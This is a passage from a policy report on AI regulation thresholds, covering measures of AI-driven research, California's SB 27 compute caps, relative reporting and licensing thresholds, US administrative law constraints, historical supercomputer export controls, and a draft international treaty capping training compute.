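The uncertainty is considerable even without saturation. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51. The best reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval spans nearly three months of progress. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, mentioned earlier, spans almost six. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A very specialized model may get a low score despite being excellent, or dangerous, in its own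 field.

Anthropic's index isn't comparable with Epoch AI's public index, because it uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks that have little overlap with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so its score of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra may be too low.

Counting unreleased models would change the result here too. Anthropic's November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, so if it were the reference and the margin were five points, Fable 5.2 would no longer be a frontier model.

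### How much of the research AI does

The third kind of measure tracks the process that pacing is supposed to control. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the longest task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete at least half the time. This length was doubling about every 3.6 months on the largely software tasks they used, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks. They add in the study's full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", so METR faces the same shortage of difficult tests as Epoch AI.

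Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the actual use of AI in research rather than its ability to do research. It uses three measures: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

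This measure is closer to the concern than loss or an index. A company whose AI systems run most of its research could improve very quickly even if its current model were slightly behind the best. But the 26% depends on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and there is no agreed definition of leading a piece of research. If a legal limit applied at 50%, a company could have an employee approve each step and report a lower figure without otherwise changing how it works.

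Outside checks have helped only partly so far. METR had unusually good access to the company that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So even a regulator who saw all the evidence would have to make a judgment, and the public couldn't check it.

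### SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, instead limits the resources that go into research, so most of the bill doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a model is. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor.

The bill applies only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development and have trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Lifland and colleagues, the spending test counts compute and staff pay over the past 12 months.

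Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of companies that the bill targets at five.

From April 1, 2027, these companies would face two restrictions. The first would cap the percentage of their compute they could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would bar them from using a frontier model to automate frontier research until a set period after its parameters last changed. During that period, they could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

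Companies would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide compute between research, reducing risk and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. The start date is ambitious, since the legislature doesn't begin work in earnest until January 4, as White points out in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

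The cap is a percentage of the company's own total, so the number of chips it allows for research rises when the company buys more. If the cap is 40%, a company with a million chips can use 400,000 of them for research. If it has four million a year later, it can use 1.6 million, so its research compute has grown as fast as it would have if there were no cap and the company had kept research at 40%. To hold research at 400,000 chips, the state would have to lower the cap to 10% over the year. The quarterly adjustments make that possible, but most of the bill's effect on the pace of progress depends on how the office uses them.

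The delay counters a feedback loop in which each new model immediately helps to build the next. Its length matters less if developers update their models often, because each update restarts the delay. With a delay of 30 days, a company that changed a model's parameters every week could never use the latest version in its research. It would have to set aside a frozen copy and wait 30 days before using it.

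Some provisions may need a performance measure after all. Mowshowitz describes SB 27 as letting the government set speed limits, and even absolute limits, on the advance of capabilities. To do so, it would have to choose between loss, an index and some other measure, and it would face the difficulties raised in Pachocki and Kaplan's exchange.

### Arguments about the bill

Lifland and colleagues, who work for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support SB 27 because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development, leaving more time for safety research and for arranging a more lasting slowdown. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they aren't neutral. Stein-Perlman, a co-author, had explained in his reply to Davidmanheim that he prefers compute caps and delays to limits on capabilities. If companies stop only at a certain level of capability, they keep discovering better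 algorithms while they wait. Anyone who steals those algorithms can then jump ahead, which would probably end the pause.

However, the 10^25 FLOP test leaves a gap. A new company could spend $5 billion a year on research, train its best model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and face neither restriction. This is a realistic concern, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, that run would match one of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP from a year earlier. Today's leading companies can't escape the cap this way, because a single past model above the threshold meets the test. They might still avoid the delay by using smaller models for research, if the bill defines a frontier model by the same threshold. The simplest fix would be to drop the compute test and rely on the $1 billion threshold alone.

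Little organized opposition was on record in the first days after the bill was introduced, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it. The most specific criticism in Mowshowitz's survey of reactions came from the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who worried about fractional compute caps but supported other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27 while expecting "some very good objections" to its main provisions. A year earlier he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill, because he would have been too worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it much later has good reason to keep his earlier view.

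Fractional caps have weaknesses. Under the same 40% cap, a company with two million chips would still have four times as much research compute as a rival with 500,000. A company could also earn a bigger research allowance by serving more customers, which favors established businesses over laboratories that do little except research. And a developer outside California's jurisdiction would face no cap.

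The harder practical problem is deciding what counts as research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would hold up even if companies relabeled their work to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The most robust definition they mention counts everything an AI company does, but then compute used for safety research or for customers would also count against the company's allowance. Each exemption for those uses gives companies another category to move work into, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to detect when they did so.

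## What a moving threshold means for reporting and licensing rules

None of the frontier AI laws described so far relies on a relative threshold alone. A legislature that wanted one would have to decide which training runs to compare, when to compare them, and who finds out how large they are. These choices matter less if the law only requires developers to report their runs, since a rough threshold is good enough for that. If developers must get a license before training, the threshold needs to reflect danger.

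### A quarterly reporting rule

Suppose a regulator publishes the training compute of the largest known finished run on the first day of each quarter. Until the next update, any developer planning a run above one tenth of that figure must report the run. On January 1 the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the reporting threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On February 1 a developer starts a nine-month run that it expects to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP at an even rate. It files a report.

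The largest known run changes three times before the run ends. By April, a rival has finished a run that it estimates used 8 × 10^26 FLOP. In July, the rival corrects its figure to 4 × 10^26, so the run that led in January is the largest again. By October, another company has finished a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Developer's compute so far (FLOP) | If the line freezes at the start | If the line moves |
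|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 0 | Covered | Covered |
| April 1 | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
| July 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| October 1 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |

With a moving threshold, the developer's status changes three times even though its plan stays the same. Keeping the threshold constant for the length of the run prevents this. The drawback is that the developer must still report, while a competitor who starts an identical run on October 1 does not have to. That seems acceptable for a reporting rule, since at worst the regulator receives a report about a run that is no longer near the state of the art.

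The rule should keep the threshold fixed during a training run but require the run to be tested again whenever the developer changes its plans. If a developer begins a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in February and extends it to 5.5 × 10^25 in August, it should report in August. The test also has to use the planned total compute. A rule that counted only the compute used so far would not cover the run in the table until mid-September, about six weeks before the run ends, whether the threshold was fixed or moving. With a moving threshold, the rule would then stop covering the run on October 1.

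A performance threshold can't work this way, because nobody knows on February 1 how well the model will score. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this makes it hard to regulate development by capability, although a regulator can apply a capability test between training and release. The EU lets providers contest their classification with forecast benchmark results, but forecasts are an unreliable basis for deciding who has duties in the first place. It is probably best to use compute for duties that apply during training and performance for duties that apply before release.

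### Secret runs and other companies' progress

The regulator needs to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, but the reporting rule itself provides most of this information. Any run that sets a record exceeds the threshold of one tenth of the old record, so its developer has to report it. As long as developers also report their final totals, the regulator learns the size of the new largest run.

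False reports and foreign developers remain problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud providers already bill customers by chip-hours, from which an inspector could estimate total operations. This would help check reports from a developer that rents chips from an American provider. It would do little about a foreign company with its own data centers, so the published figure could still be well below the true one.

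If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, publishing it reveals the size of that run, even if the company kept it secret. The regulator could instead round the threshold down to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten. Readers who saw a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then know only that the largest run used between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the regulator counted only finished runs, a company couldn't raise the threshold by announcing plans for an enormous one.

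Under a relative compute threshold, one company's larger training run can relieve other developers of a duty but never impose one, because it can only raise the threshold. The July correction in the example is an exception, but freezing the threshold deals with it. A threshold that falls as algorithms improve is harder on other developers. If one laboratory publishes a better training method, smaller companies might need a license for runs that were exempt the year before.

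### Dangerous models that others overtake

A model keeps its abilities after others surpass it. If a relative threshold decided both when a model enters the category and when it leaves, the duties on a dangerous model would lapse once others surpassed it, even if it were still just as dangerous.

Regulators can solve this by using the threshold only to decide which models enter the category. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes definitions that depend on how well regulators understand a model, and compares them to the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under that law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals made or previously made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list counts as new, and a company needs permission to manufacture it. A frontier model could likewise stay in the category until the regulator was familiar with its abilities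 and risks, even if other models overtook it sooner.

A familiar model isn't necessarily safe, so one that turned out to be dangerous would need to move to a second list with its own duties. Somebody would also have to decide when the regulator knows enough about a model. If each review took a year and 15 new models qualified annually, as Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests, the regulator would have about 15 models under review at any time. A well-staffed agency could manage that, but the backlog would grow quickly if reviews took longer.

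### Staying just below the line

A frozen threshold gives developers certainty, but also an exact number to stay under. The developer in the example could cut its run from 6 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP and would not have to report it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, about six weeks of progress would make up for the lost compute. The developer could instead wait until April, when the threshold rises to 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

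Few developers would give up six weeks at the frontier to avoid filling in a form, but more would do so to avoid a license that took six months to get. Toner and Fist made the general point that stricter requirements increase the incentive to find creative ways of counting compute. They also worried that strict rules for large clusters of advanced chips could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to monitor.

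California's SB 27 shows how companies could avoid a strict duty that applies only above a fixed compute threshold. It makes a company wait before using a new model for AI research, but only if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could still use during a delay of several months. A company could therefore do its research with a series of small, new models and lose very little. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

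Where a compute threshold is necessary, regulators can monitor compute use below it for signs that a company has split up a training run or outsourced part of it. They can also require a report from any developer that expects its model to match the best existing models, regardless of how much compute it uses. This requirement would be vague, but it would make designing a run to stay under the threshold riskier.

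### What American law allows

A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy than one in an agency's regulation and is harder to challenge in court, but only the legislature can change it. An agency can update its own regulations more easily and usually knows more about the subject, although it generally can't override a definition in the statute. Many laws put a broad definition in the statute and leave the agency to maintain a more detailed one.

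Ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow to update a threshold every quarter. The agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, publish the final rule, and then usually wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, moving from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold each year and the process took 18 months, a threshold proposed at one tenth of the largest run's compute would be about one ninety-fifth of the largest run's compute by the time it took effect.

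There are several ways to speed this up:

- Congress can shorten the comment period, remove it, or set a deadline for the final rule.
- It can authorize interim final rules, which take effect first and receive comments afterwards.
- An agency can skip steps for "good cause", such as when delay would harm the public interest. The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on selling AI chips to China.

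The best option for a relative threshold may be to put the formula in the statute. If Congress wrote "one tenth of the largest known run, published quarterly", the agency would have to find the compute used in that run, divide it by ten, and publish the result each quarter. It would still need discretion over which reports to believe, and companies could challenge those decisions.

Fast updates must also leave companies time to learn what the law requires. The institute's paper warns that an uncertain definition makes some companies comply when they don't need to and others break the law by accident. Under the constitutional principle of fair notice, the government generally can't punish a company that had no reasonable way to know what a rule required. A published number that stays fixed throughout a training run should easily meet this standard, but a duty on any model "near the state of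 the art" might not if nobody has explained what counts as near.

A second group of constraints limits how much Congress can leave to an agency. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in an energy law covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court found the law ambiguous and, as precedent then required, accepted the department's reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a law now used "frontier model" without clearly telling an agency to define it, a court would choose the definition it thought best fit the law.

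Congress can largely avoid this problem by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term and update the definition, but it must then decide how much discretion to give the agency. A law that lets the agency change only the number of operations may not let it add a performance test when efficient models start to reach frontier performance with less compute than the threshold. A very broad authorization could be challenged under the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance.

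The institute gives the example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of system that reaches the frontier with little compute. A court skeptical of regulation might decide that Congress never clearly authorized a larger licensing system with less objective criteria. Naming both compute and capabilities in the original law would make that ruling less likely.

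The Constitution also forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power. In practice, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Some justices would like a stricter test, in which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies fill in the details. A formula with a stated margin would probably do well under either test, and better than a bare instruction to keep the definition up to date.

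These doctrines apply to federal agencies. California and other states have their own rules about delegation.

### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has moved a threshold of this kind before. It limited exports of high-performance computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations. Each limit was a fixed number, but starting in the 1990s, presidents repeatedly raised it, largely on the grounds that faster computers were becoming widely available. The limit was therefore in effect a relative threshold, although officials had to update it themselves.

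In January 1996, the limit for most license-free exports rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The limit for countries like Russia and China became 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, and rose from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) lists seven revisions since 1993 that together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. Without any revisions, the controls would have covered ordinary office machines, since most new desktop computers of 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or three to six times the 1996 limit, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

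The government therefore did need to raise the limit, but GAO repeatedly criticized how it justified the increases. A 1998 law required the president to tell Congress whether foreign countries sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the changes of January 2001 were "not adequately justified", partly because the president's report didn't cover all the military uses.

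The 2002 increase is the most useful case for AI because it depended on a claim about the state of the art. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, capable of nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce Department officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

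The industry wanted a higher limit, and the government relied on the industry's account of how fast the technology was moving. A regulator that sets an AI threshold from companies' own reports could make the same mistake. The incentives might differ, since a leading developer gains little from a higher threshold that it will exceed anyway, but companies just above the threshold would benefit from an inflated reference figure.

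Buyers could also get around the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, while countries could exceed the limit by linking many slower, uncontrolled computers. The State Department thought linking had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that linked machines weren't as capable as a single fast one. The closest equivalent in AI is splitting a training run into parts that each fall below the threshold, which is why the EU and California count cumulative compute.

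Updates were slow even when governments agreed on them. On December 10, 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *High Performance Computer Update* that the general control level would rise from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. This put into effect a change made to an international control list in December 2002.

Government and industry officials eventually told GAO that the unit itself, MTOPS, no longer captured what modern computers could do. By the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government had switched to weighted teraflops, although GAO found that the government's latest justification still didn't fully meet the 1998 law's requirements. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years because of the outdated measure. A law that lets officials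 change only the number would adapt poorly to a similar change in AI, such as a shift from pretraining to inference.

### Why a license needs a different line

A reporting rule is meant to show the government what is new, so its threshold can rise with the largest training runs. Reporting can also be strictly enforced without becoming a license. Toner and Fist suggested that a company might have to register a model before anyone could legally use, sell or buy it. The company would have to supply information, but no official would have to decide that the model was safe.

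A licensing rule does require that decision. Its purpose is to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model, even if many better models already exist. The ideal threshold would therefore be a fixed level of capability, so a threshold set in compute would have to fall as efficiency improves.

An early version of California's SB 1047 contained a threshold like this, although the bill wasn't a licensing scheme. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with that much in 2024. The second threshold would fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026 if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or to about 1.4 × 10^25 if it improved 2.7-fold a year.

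A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would have had trouble knowing whether the bill covered the run. An agency could solve this by publishing an official figure each year, but a federal law would need to authorize this explicitly, or companies could challenge the figure under *Loper Bright*. The agency would also have to choose among widely differing estimates of efficiency. For a license, it might reasonably choose one of the lower thresholds and exempt developers who could show that their models were weaker.

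Within a few months, the legislature had replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost floor. The performance test would have lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved, so that the bill didn't miss efficient models. The cost floor would instead raise the threshold as compute got cheaper, to avoid covering cheap, unremarkable models. Both concerns are legitimate, but the cost floor is a poor fit for a rule about danger, because a cheaper model can do as much harm as an expensive one.

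A threshold based on danger doesn't have to keep falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a regulator could raise or abolish a threshold once developers had shown that models of that size were safe, or once society had adequate protection against them. For instance, if better defenses made a certain kind of cyberattack harmless, a model's ability to carry it out would no longer be a reason to require a license.

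A law could set separate thresholds for reporting and licensing. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, an American proposal, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and permit for those trained with more. Setting the licensing threshold higher makes sense while the largest models are the most dangerous. But if the licensing threshold tracked the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the reporting threshold tracked the largest training runs, the licensing threshold could eventually fall below the reporting one. Some models would then need a license but be too small to require a report, so regulators would have to get the information from the license application.

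### A worldwide ceiling on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further than licensing. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and each have a veto. The draft sets these limits:

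- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits need advance approval. The developer must disclose its code, data and estimated compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must give written permission at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The ceiling for new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is also below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The precedent they cite for a ceiling below the current maximum is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced countries to scrap existing warships.

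A relative threshold would make no sense under a ceiling on training compute. If nobody could train a larger model, the largest run would not grow, so a threshold set at one tenth of it would not rise, even as better algorithms made each permitted run more capable. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use compute as a substitute and deliberately set the ceiling low.

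The figures also show how quickly a fixed ceiling would weaken. The draft allows groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to operate without monitoring. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, an unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 can do today. At the sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. The ceiling would then have to drop to a level that 16 unmonitored chips could reach in a week. No adjustment to the threshold would work for long if algorithms kept improving this way, which is the main reason the draft also restricts research on better algorithms and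 allows only approved techniques in monitored runs.

Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP based on mid-2025 algorithms and left some room for those algorithms to improve. By December 2026, the ceiling might already need to be roughly 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP to keep capability at the level they considered safe, depending on which of the two rates is right. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, so a real negotiation would presumably start from newer ones.

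The draft allows much faster changes to the limits than American rulemaking does. The head of its technical body can change them immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs approval from an executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either country can therefore restore the old limit by refusing to approve the change.

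The article on training doesn't exempt runs already under way when the ceiling is lowered. Suppose a developer has permission for a 60-day run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and on day 30 the technical body lowers the ceiling to 3 × 10^23. The developer has used 4 × 10^23, so it would have to stop. If China or the United States then refused to approve the lower limit, the developer could apply to resume a month later. Interrupting a run this way would be unreasonable if the developer only owed the government a report. But when a ceiling is meant to prevent a catastrophe, fixing the limit at the start of a run would let the developer finish the run that had prompted the emergency change.
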